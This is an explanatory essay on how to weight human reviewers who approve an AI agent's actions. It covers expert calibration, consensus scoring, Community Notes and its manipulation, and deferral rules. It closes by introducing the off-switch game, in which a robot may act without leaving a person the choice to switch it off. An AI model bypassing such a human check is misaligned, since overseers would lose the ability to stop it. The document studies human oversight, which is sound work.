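The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, is the best-known method for weighting experts by tested performance. It combines experts' estimates of quantities that nobody can measure in practice, such as a chemical's toxicity to humans. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels that used the method, on subjects including nuclear safety, volcanoes and banking.

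The analyst begins with about ten *calibration questions* from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends at least fifteen questions, though the original advice was eight to ten. For each question, an expert gives three figures: a low one that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle estimate, and a high one that she thinks has a 95% chance of being too high.

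These figures divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges her own uncertainty well, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how many fell into each interval and measures the mismatch as 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions, *s* the observed share in each interval and *p* the expected share. The expert's score for *statistical accuracy* is the probability, taken from a chi-square distribution, that an expert with accurate ranges would show at least this much mismatch by chance.

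With ten questions, the best possible result is one true value in each outer interval and four in each inner one, which scores 0.83. An expert with three true values in each outer interval and two in each inner one scores about 0.002. Six of the ten true values fall outside her ranges, which should hold nine, so she is badly overconfident.

The score is coarse, however. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts who gave identical ranges and differed only in four middle estimates. The first expert got all four exactly right but scored 0.39, while the second scored 0.83, because a true value equal to the middle estimate counts as falling below it. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into a gap like this when both scores are well above 0.05.

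A second score measures *informativeness*, which is how far the expert's estimates depart from treating all values in the range as equally likely. For a percentage between 0 and 100, figures of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and figures of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2. An expert could raise this score by giving very narrow ranges, but she would usually lose far more on statistical accuracy.

The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores and gives a weight of zero to anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. The analyst then rescales the remaining products to add up to 1 and uses them as the weights. Suppose three experts have accuracy scores of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.002 and informativeness scores of 0.55, 1.2 and 2. Their products are about 0.46, 0.47 and 0.004. The first two would get almost equal weights, and the third would get less than half of one percent of the total even without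 a cut-off.

The analyst sets the cut-off by trying each expert's accuracy score in turn. Each trial produces a weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions, which the analyst scores on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off that gives the highest combined score. A cut-off can remove experts only from the bottom of the accuracy ranking. In a Dutch study of office rents, combining two of the property managers would have scored better than using the best one alone, but no cut-off could keep both and exclude a third who was more accurate than one of them.

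According to Cooke and Goossens, this restriction ensures that, over many questions, experts get their highest expected weight by stating what they really believe. That partly answers the worry that scoring gives reviewers a reason to approve when in doubt. But it protects only against experts who misstate their beliefs, and a company that picks the questions can still pick ones that favour compliant reviewers.

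Hanea and Nane explain that the model was built for continuous quantities, so it does not transfer directly to people who approve and reject. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but analysts rarely use it, and it needs many more questions. An organization can still follow the model's general approach, which is to test people on questions with known answers, set a minimum standard, and score the panel's combined verdict as well as its members. For a coding agent, the known answers could come from seeded errors, which are known bad actions placed in the review queue. Hanea and Nane also advise asking calibration questions in the same format as the real ones, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. A quiz on security policy would be a poor substitute for real approval prompts.

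### What equal weighting throws away

Suppose one typical reviewer and two weak ones judge every action by majority vote. They catch 38.4% of harmful actions and stop 5.6% of harmless ones, which is worse on both counts than the typical reviewer alone. If each of them has a veto instead, they catch 85.3% of harmful actions but also stop about 40% of harmless ones. Neither rule gives more weight to the typical reviewer, whose verdict carries far more information than the others'.

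Supporters of performance weighting say that experts on real panels differ widely in accuracy. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, looked at 33 applications of the Classical Model and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in an older group of studies scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy. Equal weighting gives an expert whose ranges repeatedly miss the true value as much influence as one whose ranges are narrow and contain it.

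According to Cooke and Goossens, an equal-weight average is usually slightly less accurate than a performance-weighted one and much less informative, because it spreads its probability over every expert's range. Occasionally the difference in accuracy is larger. In a study of how fast airborne radioactive material settles on surfaces, the equal-weight average of eight experts scored 0.001 for statistical accuracy, while the performance-weighted average scored 0.52. Thirteen of the 14 true values were higher than the equal-weight average's middle estimates.

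In 27 of the 45 panels, performance weighting scored higher than both equal weighting and the best single expert. In another 15, it gave all the weight to one expert. The best single expert scored highest in two panels and equal weighting in one. Most of these scores come from the same questions used to set the weights, so they don't establish that the advantage would hold on new questions.

The same research also gives some support to equal votes. Only 6.7% of the pooled results that Hanea and Nane examined scored below 0.05, and a third of those pooled results used equal weights. Simple averaging of experts' judgments evidently removes much of their individual error. Cooke and Goossens accept that there is no scientific objection to equal weights if the resulting average is accurate enough, and that no theorem guarantees their own weights will do better.

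They also recognise that some panels exist to represent groups with a stake in the outcome. Equal weights can be deliberate in such a panel, whose aim they call *political consensus*. Performance weighting serves what they call *rational consensus*, in which the members agree on a method before anyone knows its result. Anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the method broke a condition that any scientific method should meet. Reviewers could make the same kind of agreement with their employer before anyone has a score, which would make a low weight harder to dismiss as a punishment.

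Cooke and Goossens tell clients who worry about excluding an expert that "zero weight does not mean zero value". They say that other members have usually already contributed what that expert knows, and that the panel is more secure because it could lose a member without changing its answer much. This argument is weaker for reviewers of agent actions. One reviewer may be the only person to notice a particular kind of harm, and if that reviewer has zero weight, their rejection of the action would change nothing.

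Performance weighting also takes a lot of work. Most of the Delft studies took between one and three person-months, and Cooke and Goossens say they would have taken somewhat less if analysts did not have to develop questions with known answers.

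## The case for weighting reviewers by agreement with others

Performance weighting needs test questions with known answers, and for many decisions, such as whether a shortlist is fair, nobody has any. *Consensus scoring* avoids the problem by judging reviewers on their agreement with the group's final verdict.

The reasoning is that accurate reviewers agree with each other more often than they would by chance because they are responding to the same facts, while a reviewer who guesses agrees with them only by luck.

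However, counting agreements is too crude when nearly every action is harmless. Suppose a reviewer who approves everything without reading it joins two typical reviewers on a panel that decides by majority. At the running example's rates, he agrees with the panel on 99.7% of actions, while each of the others agrees with it on only 95.2%, so he gets the best consensus score. To infer accuracy from agreement, an employer therefore needs a method that can separate harmful actions from harmless ones without labels.

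### Estimating answers and error rates together

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, using anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients as their example. If an employer knew which actions were harmful, she could count each reviewer's errors, and if she knew the reviewers' error rates, she could use the weighting rule for catch rates and false-alarm rates to work out which actions were probably harmful. She knows neither, so the method starts with a guess about which actions were harmful, uses it to estimate the error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the figures stop changing.

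Write *q* for the estimated chance that an action is harmful. The opening guess can be the majority's verdict, with *q* = 1 if most reviewers rejected the action and *q* = 0 if most approved it. Each reviewer's rates are then

catch rate = (sum of *q* over the actions she rejected) / (sum of *q* over all actions)

false-alarm rate = (sum of 1 − *q* over the actions she rejected) / (sum of 1 − *q* over all actions)

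and the average of *q* is the estimated base rate. To update *q* for an action, the method starts from the odds implied by the base rate and multiplies them by each reviewer's likelihood ratio.

Suppose reviewers A, B and C judge the same 200 actions. They all agree on 90. A disagrees with the other two on 26, B on another 42 and C on the remaining 42. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the majority rejected half of the actions in each of these four groups and approved the other half. The estimated base rate of harmful actions then stays at 50%, and each reviewer's estimated accuracy is the same for harmful and harmless actions.

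| Stage | A's estimated accuracy | B's and C's estimated accuracy | Chance that B and C are right when A disagrees with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening guess, from majority verdicts | 87% | 79% | 68% |
| After one round | 85% | 74% | 59% |
| After six rounds | 87% | 71% | 49% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 38% |

At first the method accepts B and C's shared verdict on the 26 actions where A disagrees with both. But B and C often disagree with each other, so their estimated accuracy falls and their shared verdict counts for less. By the sixth round, the method gives slightly more weight to A's verdict on those actions. The invented counts are exactly what reviewers with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% would produce on average if they erred independently. In that case, following A would give the right decision on 180 actions, compared with about 174 for majority vote.

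Pairwise agreement rates help show which reviewers are more accurate. Reviewer A agrees with each of B and C on 66% of actions, but B and C agree with each other on only 58%. A reviewer who is usually right will agree more often with everyone else, even with colleagues who are wrong quite often.

Agreement alone can't show that the reviewers are better than chance, so the analyst has to assume it. Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would fit the same counts equally well, with every answer reversed.

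The method also depends heavily on reviewers making mistakes independently. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C, who are each right 70% of the time, now always make the same mistakes because they see the same uninformative screen. B and C agree on every action, and A agrees with each of them on 66%. These rates fit best with B and C being perfect and A being right 66% of the time, so the method ranks the best reviewer last. Collecting more verdicts would only strengthen the statistical support for this wrong ranking.

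The method may also fail to separate harmful actions from harmless ones, because it splits actions into whichever two groups best account for the pattern of verdicts. If reviewers disagree mainly about untidy code, the groups may be tidy and untidy code. This is a serious risk when harm is rare. In the running example, two typical reviewers agree on 90.47% of actions. If each judged a different action, their verdicts would still match 90.38% of the time, because both approve nearly everything. Shared recognition of harm therefore adds less than one agreement per 1,000 actions, and a shared habit could easily add more.

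### Rewarding informative agreement

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced *peer prediction* in 2005 to encourage people to report honestly when nobody can check their answers. It rewards each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. In one later version, two reviewers gain points when their judgments of the same action match and lose points when their judgments of different actions match. A reviewer who approves everything earns no net points, because their judgments match the other reviewer's equally often in both cases.

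Two honest typical reviewers would score higher than he does, but by less than one point per 1,000 actions, so chance would outweigh that advantage for a long time. Peer prediction is also vulnerable to collusion. Two reviewers who both reject every command containing the word "delete" would score very well without reading anything else.

Reviewers can also assess each other directly. A colleague can judge both a rejection and the written reason for it. But this repeats the original problem, because someone must decide how much each colleague's assessment should count.

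PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, offers one solution. Each reviewer divides her influence equally among the colleagues she endorses, and each reviewer's influence is the total she receives. Suppose A endorses B, C endorses A, and B endorses both A and C. The shares that satisfy this rule are 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C. B has only one endorsement but as much influence as A, because A endorses no one else and so gives B all of her influence.

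But if A and B endorse only each other and C endorses A, A and B end up with all the influence and C with none. PageRank softens this by giving everyone a small fixed share, though a group can still gain influence when its members endorse each other. The team behind Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, considered PageRank among other methods that resist manipulation, according to Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*. They chose a method that checks whether people who usually disagree agree on a particular note.

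### How Community Notes decides what to show

Twitter (now X) launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X says a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. There is no answer key for helpfulness, so the system bases everything, including the raters' standing, on patterns of agreement.

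The algorithm converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the equation it fits to them:

*r* = *μ* + *h* + *i* + *f* × *g*

Here *r* is one person's rating of one note, *μ* is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, *h* is how much more generous this rater is than others, and *i* is the note's helpfulness. The rater's position on a scale of viewpoints is *f*, and the note's position on the same scale is *g*, so *f* × *g* is positive when the note suits the rater's side and negative when it doesn't. The algorithm isn't given information about anyone's politics. It finds the values of the other terms that best reproduce all the ratings at once, much as Dawid and Skene's method finds answers and error rates together.

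The algorithm shows a note if *i* is at least 0.4 and classifies it as Not Helpful if *i* is below −0.05. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a further condition, that *g* must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X frequently adds to and adjusts these core rules.

Suppose two raters of average generosity have *f* = 0.5 and *f* = −0.5, and *μ* = 0.1. For a note with *i* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.4, the equation predicts ratings of 0.8 from the first rater and 0.4 from the second. For a note with *i* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.8, it predicts 0.8 and 0. The first rater has the same predicted rating for both notes, but only the first note is shown, because more of her support for the second comes from her viewpoint.

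The fitting procedure is designed to attribute a note's support to viewpoint wherever viewpoint could explain it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the procedure penalises large values of *h* and *i* five times as heavily as large values of *f* and *g*. A note therefore needs support from both sides to overcome this tendency.

### How raters gain and lose influence

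The system also scores the people. An older version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* sets out a filter that decides whose ratings count in a second round of scoring. A rater's score is

(*s* − 10*h*) / *t*

where *t* is the number of her ratings that qualify for scoring and *s* is the number of those that matched the note's final status. In this formula, *h* counts the times she rated as helpful a note that other raters strongly agreed was abusive. Her ratings count in the second round only if the score is at least 0.66.

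A rater with 24 matches out of 30 qualifying ratings scores 0.8 and passes. If she also rated one abusive note as helpful, she scores 0.47 and fails. The filter is all or nothing, so a rater who scores 0.67 has the same influence in the second round as one who scores 0.99.

A rating qualifies only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received its status. Otherwise people could build a perfect record by rating old notes whose outcome they already knew. The rater must also have made at least ten ratings.

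Under the same rules, raters who write notes can also lose influence because of how their peers rate those notes. If the share of a writer's notes that end up Helpful is less than five times the share that end up Not Helpful, her ratings of other people's notes stop counting. This assumes that a poor writer is probably a poor judge, which may be true of fact-checking, but it would be odd to assume, say, that a poor engineer is probably a poor code reviewer.

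In September 2022, Twitter added *Rating Impact*, a score that rises when a person's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors can only rate notes until their score reaches 5, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), which takes the figure from X's 2025 documentation. Writers lose the right to submit notes if the final status of at least three of their latest five was Not Helpful, according to Alimohammadi and colleagues, who cite the August 2025 version of the guide.

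Community Notes therefore ties three kinds of influence to agreement with the group: whether a person's ratings count, whether she can write notes, and whether she can keep writing them. A company could copy any of these separately. For instance, it might count every reviewer's verdict equally but let only those with a record of agreement approve new rules for the agent.

### Human raters and AI-written notes

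Since September 2025, X has let AI accounts write Community Notes, so the same human raters who review people's notes now review an AI system's proposals too. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, examined the first seven months. In that time, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and their share of all new notes rose from 0.2% in September to 12.7% in March 2026.

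| September 2025 to March 2026 | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown publicly | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Judged Not Helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Still needing more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Shown, as a share of notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

AI writers have better figures than people, but these measure whether raters with different viewpoints approved of a note, which isn't quite the same as whether it was right. When raters marked a note as unhelpful, they said it wasn't needed 50.6% of the time for AI notes and 42.4% for human notes. They called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones. A fluent, neutral note with two links may be easier to agree on even if its content is no better, and Purnell did not compare the notes with an independent fact-check.

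Most AI notes never reach a verdict, and X doesn't show them. Some have too few ratings, and others have plenty of support, but mainly from one side. Delay does relatively little harm here, since the post stays up without a note. But an agent waiting for permission to run a command can't wait six hours, the median time an AI note took to get a verdict.

The method also requires many human ratings. Purnell's totals work out at about 55 ratings for each AI note written and 304 for each one shown. For an agent that proposes 50 actions a day, getting 55 verdicts on each action would take 55 reviewers, each judging all 50. Few companies would pay for that, and the method may not work with only three verdicts per action.

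### When the consensus moves

Consensus scoring treats the group's final verdict as the correct answer, but verdicts on Community Notes often change. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 30.2% later lost their Helpful status. Once a note was public, it attracted many more ratings, and people tended to support it if they shared the writer's views and rate it down if they held opposing ones. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear.

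A rater who called one of these notes helpful agreed with the group on Tuesday but may have disagreed with it by Friday, even though neither the note nor her judgement had changed. Her score would depend partly on who rated the note later.

People can also move the consensus on purpose. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings and found that if 5% to 20% of raters were dishonest, they could keep helpful notes of their choice from appearing. The filter on raters removes such people while they are rare, but once there are enough of them to shift the group's verdicts, their ratings start to match those verdicts and the filter no longer identifies them. The Columbia Journalism Review has reported attempts by groups on Telegram to get notes taken down in this way.

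The algorithm also withheld helpful notes when raters were honest. It withheld only 1.3% of them when every simulated rater judged every note, but more than 40% when ratings were as sparse as they are on X, under every set of conditions the study tried. These results depend on Truong and colleagues' assumptions about how people rate, but the gap suggests that sparse ratings cause much of the error.

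Deliberate attacks are less of a worry for a company's own review queue, because an employer knows who its reviewers are and can stop outsiders from joining. But an honest majority with a shared blind spot can distort the weights in the same way. If most of a team believes a certain command is safe, the one reviewer who knows better will look unreliable each time she rejects it.

### The pressure to conform

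The main objection to consensus scoring is that once reviewers know agreement earns them influence, they have a reason to report what they expect the group to decide. Their verdicts then lose the independence that made agreement informative. This objection is different from the complaint that groups are sometimes wrong.

Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model. A rater's report is a weighted average of her own view and the consensus she expects:

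report = *ρ* × own view + (1 − *ρ*) × expected consensus

If a rater thinks a note deserves 0, expects the group to settle on 1, and puts a weight of *ρ* = 0.6 on her own view, she reports 0.4. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that *ρ* is lower on controversial notes, where disagreeing with the group is riskier. They prove that the algorithm's estimates of helpfulness are then wrong for at least some notes, however many people rate them. Adding raters averages out their individual errors but doesn't remove a distortion they all share.

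They then looked for this behaviour in public data from before and after Rating Impact was introduced, using 1 October 2022 as the cutoff. X does not publish raters' past viewpoint scores, so they reconstructed them week by week with X's own code. Raters fell into two clusters, a majority and a minority. The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% before the change to 36.2% after it, and the remaining minority raters were closer to the centre on average.

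New raters could explain such a shift, so Alimohammadi and colleagues also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after. The correlation between their ratings and *f* × *g*, the match between rater and note, fell from 0.79 to 0.53, meaning they had become less likely to rate a note according to which side it suited. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

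### Did Rating Impact cause the change?

All of this is what we would expect if the new score had pushed people to conform, but any of three other events in the same few weeks could have changed how people rated notes and which notes there were to rate. On 6 October 2022, five days after the dividing line, Twitter made helpful notes visible to everyone in the United States. Only a small group had seen them before, so raters now had a much larger audience. Elon Musk bought the company later that month, and the US midterm elections followed in November.

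Twitter also loosened its definition of a helpful note around the same time, as Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge. They try to allow for this by comparing controversial and uncontroversial posts. In the first twelve weeks, the chance of getting a note rated Helpful rose about 9 points more for uncontroversial posts. But this comparison works only if the looser definition would have helped both kinds of post equally. If more of the notes on uncontroversial posts had been just short of the old standard, the looser definition would have produced a gap even if no one conformed.

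The threat of losing the right to write notes also can't have been as immediate for the 1,202 established raters as the study implies. In an announcement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, Twitter said that the September rule had required only new contributors to earn the right to write. It extended the rule to everyone else in December, a change that Weatherbed (2022) reported on the 21st in *Twitter won't let you write your own Community Notes right away*. The study's comparison ends on 1 January 2023, so the established raters were exempt for nearly all of the period in which their behaviour changed. They may still have responded to the score itself, or guessed that the rule would soon reach them.

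The staggered start could have provided a better test, because for about three months only newcomers had to earn writing rights. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared newcomers with established raters and found that the established raters moved further towards the majority. They take this as a sign that people who lived through the change became more strategic. One might have expected the opposite from Twitter's account of the rule, but newcomers may have conformed from their first day and so had no further to move. The result therefore fits both explanations and doesn't help much in choosing between them.

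After the change, the algorithm's errors in predicting ratings a week ahead rose by 76%, which also fits poorly with conformity. If raters were all aiming at the same expected verdict, their ratings should have become more alike and presumably easier to predict. They might have become harder to predict if people were guessing the consensus badly, or if the growing programme had more varied notes and raters.

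The data show that ratings became less tied to viewpoint while minority raters moved towards the centre and away from controversy. Rating Impact may not have been responsible, because several possible causes arrived together and the before-and-after comparison had no unaffected group to help separate them. The incentive to agree is still clear, and an employer shouldn't need proof from Twitter to worry about it. A company with enough reviewers could test its effect by telling a random half that agreement will count towards their standing, then checking whether that half begins to agree more.

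### Weighting by stability instead of agreement

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a way to weight raters that does not penalise dissent as such. Their method first fits the usual equation, then calculates each rating's *residual*, which is the actual rating minus the one the equation predicts for that rater and note. The average of a rater's squared residuals measures how erratic the rater is, and the rater's weight is 1 divided by that average. The method then fits the equation again with these weights.

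Suppose one rater's ratings typically differ from the equation's predictions by 0.1 and another's by 0.3. Their average squared residuals are 0.01 and 0.09, so their weights are 100 and about 11, which gives the steadier rater nine times the influence. She may belong to the minority and disagree with most people about most political notes, but the equation already accounts for her viewpoint through *f*, so this predictable disagreement doesn't lower her weight.

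Alimohammadi and colleagues tested the method by using each week's data to predict the following week's ratings, from July 2023 to June 2024. The median error was 28% smaller than with the unweighted version, and the mean error was 5.7% smaller. The typical prediction therefore improved considerably, while the large errors that dominate a mean apparently remained. The test was fair in that the predictions were made without using the ratings they were checked against. However, more accurate predictions of ratings are not evidence that the right notes are being shown.

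Alimohammadi and colleagues also prove that, of all the ways to weight raters in this equation, theirs gives the most precise estimates in a large system. The proof assumes that everyone reports honestly. They leave open whether people would behave differently under the new weights, so the theorem doesn't resolve the objection that prompted the method. Raters might learn to be predictable instead of learning to agree with others, and a rater can be very predictable by judging every note purely by its politics.

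Rare harm causes a worse problem. In the running example, suppose a rejection scores 1, an approval scores 0, and viewpoints are ignored. A typical reviewer rejects 5% of harmless actions, and since the equation can't predict which ones, her average squared residual is about 0.048. The man who approves everything differs much from the equation's prediction only when an action is harmful, which happens once in 1,000 times, so his average is about 0.0004. The method would give him more than a hundred times her weight.

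A reviewer who approves everything would stand out more on Community Notes, where raters mark about a third of notes as unhelpful, so his predictions would often be wrong. In a queue where nearly everything deserves approval, he looks reliable. The employer could expose him by planting a few errors, but would then still need items with known answers.

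## The case for letting a model decide when the human's judgement counts

Performance weighting and consensus scoring usually give a reviewer the same weight on every action, although her accuracy may vary a great deal between kinds of action. Someone who maintains databases may spot a dangerous deletion at once but have no idea whether a refund breaks company policy. A model can vary her influence too by giving each case to whoever is most likely to be right about it.

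### Learning to defer

The standard method is *learning to defer*. A model trains on past cases with known answers, together with the verdicts that particular reviewers gave on them. For a new case, it estimates the chance that its own answer is correct and the chance that each reviewer's would be. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) proves that if all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to follow whoever has the highest chance. Write *p*₀ for the model's chance of being right on this case and *p*ⱼ for reviewer *j*'s chance. The model decides the case itself if

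*p*₀ ≥ *p*ⱼ for every reviewer *j*,

and otherwise it passes the case to the reviewer with the largest *p*ⱼ.

Suppose Ana looks after a company's databases and Ben handles its customer accounts. An agent proposes three actions:

| Proposed action | Model's chance of being right | Ana's | Ben's | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test suite | 99% | 95% | 95% | Model |
| Delete an old backup folder | 70% | 92% | 75% | Ana |
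| Refund a customer | 60% | 65% | 75% | Ben |

The expected accuracy over the three cases is 88.7%. Ana would reach 84% if she judged all of them, Ben about 82% and the model about 76%. No fixed ranking of Ana, Ben and the model could do as well, because each is the best judge of one action.

An older method, Chow's rule, uses only the model's confidence. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes it as the special case in which the second decision-maker is always right. With a perfect reviewer, the only reason not to ask is the cost of the reviewer's time, so the model should hand over a case whenever the expected loss from its own errors exceeds that cost. Real reviewers make mistakes, and a rule that ignores those mistakes can send a case to someone less likely than the model to get it right.

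The accuracy rule needs changing when harm is rare. In the running example, approving everything is more accurate than asking the typical reviewer, so a model following the rule would never ask her. The company should compare expected losses instead. Suppose letting a harmful action through is 100 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, and the reviewer's error rates stay the same however risky the action looks. The model should then approve an action itself if it estimates the chance of harm at below about 0.07%, pass it to her between 0.07% and 3.1%, and block it itself above that.

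The upper limit keeps the most suspicious actions away from her because her approval is too weak a reason to release them, as with the weighting rule. A reviewer who catches 95% of harmful actions and has the same false-alarm rate could usefully decide actions with up to about a 16% chance of harm.

A model can also learn to handle the cases its reviewers judge poorly. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows why a model trained without regard to its reviewers may not learn to do this. In the paper's example, the expert judges a majority group of cases well, so the model should concentrate on the minority group.

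In a hypothetical example, a reviewer is right on 95% of 800 routine cases and 55% of 200 unusual ones. A simple model trained alone may concentrate on the routine cases because there are more of them, and be right on 90% of those and 60% of the unusual ones. The best routing sends routine cases to the reviewer and unusual ones to the model, for an overall accuracy of 88%. If the model had concentrated on the unusual cases instead and reached 90% there, the same routing would give 94%.

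A company that buys a finished agent usually can't retrain it like this and can only add a routing rule on top. The company also needs a record of each reviewer's past verdicts to estimate how likely she is to be right, and a newly hired reviewer has no such record.

### When reviewers have limited time

If reviewers don't have time for every case the rule sends them, the company should rank the cases by how much review would improve the decision and work down the list until time runs out. In the table, review adds 22 percentage points to the chance of a correct decision on the deletion and 15 on the refund. If there is time for only one review, Ana should judge the deletion. A rule based on the model's confidence alone would send her the refund instead, because the model is less sure about it.

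When some errors are worse than others, the company should rank cases by how much harm it expects review to prevent. If each reviewer has her own limit on how many cases she can take, the company also has to consider who would decide a case otherwise. Suppose two deletions arrive and Ana has time for only one. She should take the one where she is more accurate than the next-best judge by the larger margin, even if she is slightly more likely to be right about the other.

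Limiting referrals also makes the estimates more trustworthy, because a catch rate the company measured at ten cases a day may not hold when a tired reviewer judges fifty.

### A fact-checking experiment

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested a simple form of allocation at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI rater researched each sentence on the web and judged it 50 times. Its verdict was the most common answer, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that answer. Several people recruited through the Prolific website also judged each sentence, without help.

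The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human raters 71.3%. Giving people those 280 sentences and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Weighting the raters by overall accuracy would have missed this gain, because it would have favoured the AI on every sentence.

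That is a gain of about 30 sentences, and it required people to judge 15% of the set. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates it a little. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

Jain and colleagues then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. Raters who saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI misjudged. The researchers call this over-reliance. Seeing the verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

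Showing raters search results and quoted evidence without the AI's verdict worked better. On low-confidence sentences that the AI had judged correctly, this raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, too small a difference to mean much. This makes sense because the system refers sentences to a person when the model is likely to be wrong, and showing her the model's conclusion gives her a reason to repeat the mistake.

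With evidence to help the raters, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, did worse than those who had no help.

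Individual raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. A company that had fixed its routing rule after the first round would have underestimated their later accuracy by several points and probably sent them too few cases.

### How good the reviewer has to be

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, approach limited reviewer time from the other direction. They set a target for how often the final decision must be right and look for the least human review that meets it. Their test case is clinical audit, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent states its confidence in its answer, and any answer below a threshold goes to a clinician. The reliability of the whole system is

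*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *r*,

where *c* is the share of answers that the system accepts without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those, and *r* is the share of the remaining cases that the clinicians get right.

They tested 16 agents, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. At the threshold they chose for Claude, the system accepted 70.4% of Claude's answers, and about 84% of those were right. With *r* at 0.90, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%.

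OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy as Sonnet 5 when working alone, 72.8% against 72.5%. But clinicians had to review 39.2% of its cases to reach a target of 76%, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because GPT-5.4's stated confidence was a less reliable guide to which of its answers were right. How often the reviewer's judgement counts therefore depends partly on how well the agent identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong.

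The value of 0.90 for *r* is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. Chatrath and colleagues reran the analysis for 16 agents at 31 reliability targets, which makes 496 combinations:

| Assumed reviewer success | Average share of cases sent to review | Highest target met without reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 76.3% | 0.775 |
| 0.85 | 65.1% | 0.805 |
| 0.90 | 53.0% | at least 0.85 |
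| 1.00 | 38.9% | at least 0.85 |

Lowering the reviewer's assumed success rate from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the share of cases reviewed by 23 percentage points. A less accurate reviewer corrects fewer errors per case, so she must review more cases to achieve the same improvement. At 0.80, 311 of the 496 combinations sent every case to a person, leaving the agent nothing to decide. The exact ceiling of 0.775 depends partly on the method's safety margin, which adds five points to the target when a threshold is chosen.

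The formula also assumes that *r* is the same at every threshold, though Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that cases selected for review may be harder than average. They were harder in the Google DeepMind experiment, where the human majority was right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of those the AI was unsure about. That drop of about nine points is nearly as large as the gap between 0.90 and 0.80. An employer who measures reviewers on ordinary cases and then sends them only difficult ones could easily overestimate their accuracy by this much.

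As a useful check, Chatrath and colleagues calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which an arrangement still passes. For the 76% target, Sonnet 5's arrangement passes if clinicians get at least 67.7% of their cases right. The arrangement for GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, needs 89.0%. A hospital unsure of its reviewers would have good reason to prefer the first, even if both pass at a reviewer success rate of 90%.

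### The off-switch game

In learning to defer, a designer builds the routing rule. Researchers have also studied the related question of when a machine whose only aim was to benefit a person would gain by leaving the final decision to her. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth 0. She decides based on *U*, but the robot has only an estimate of it.

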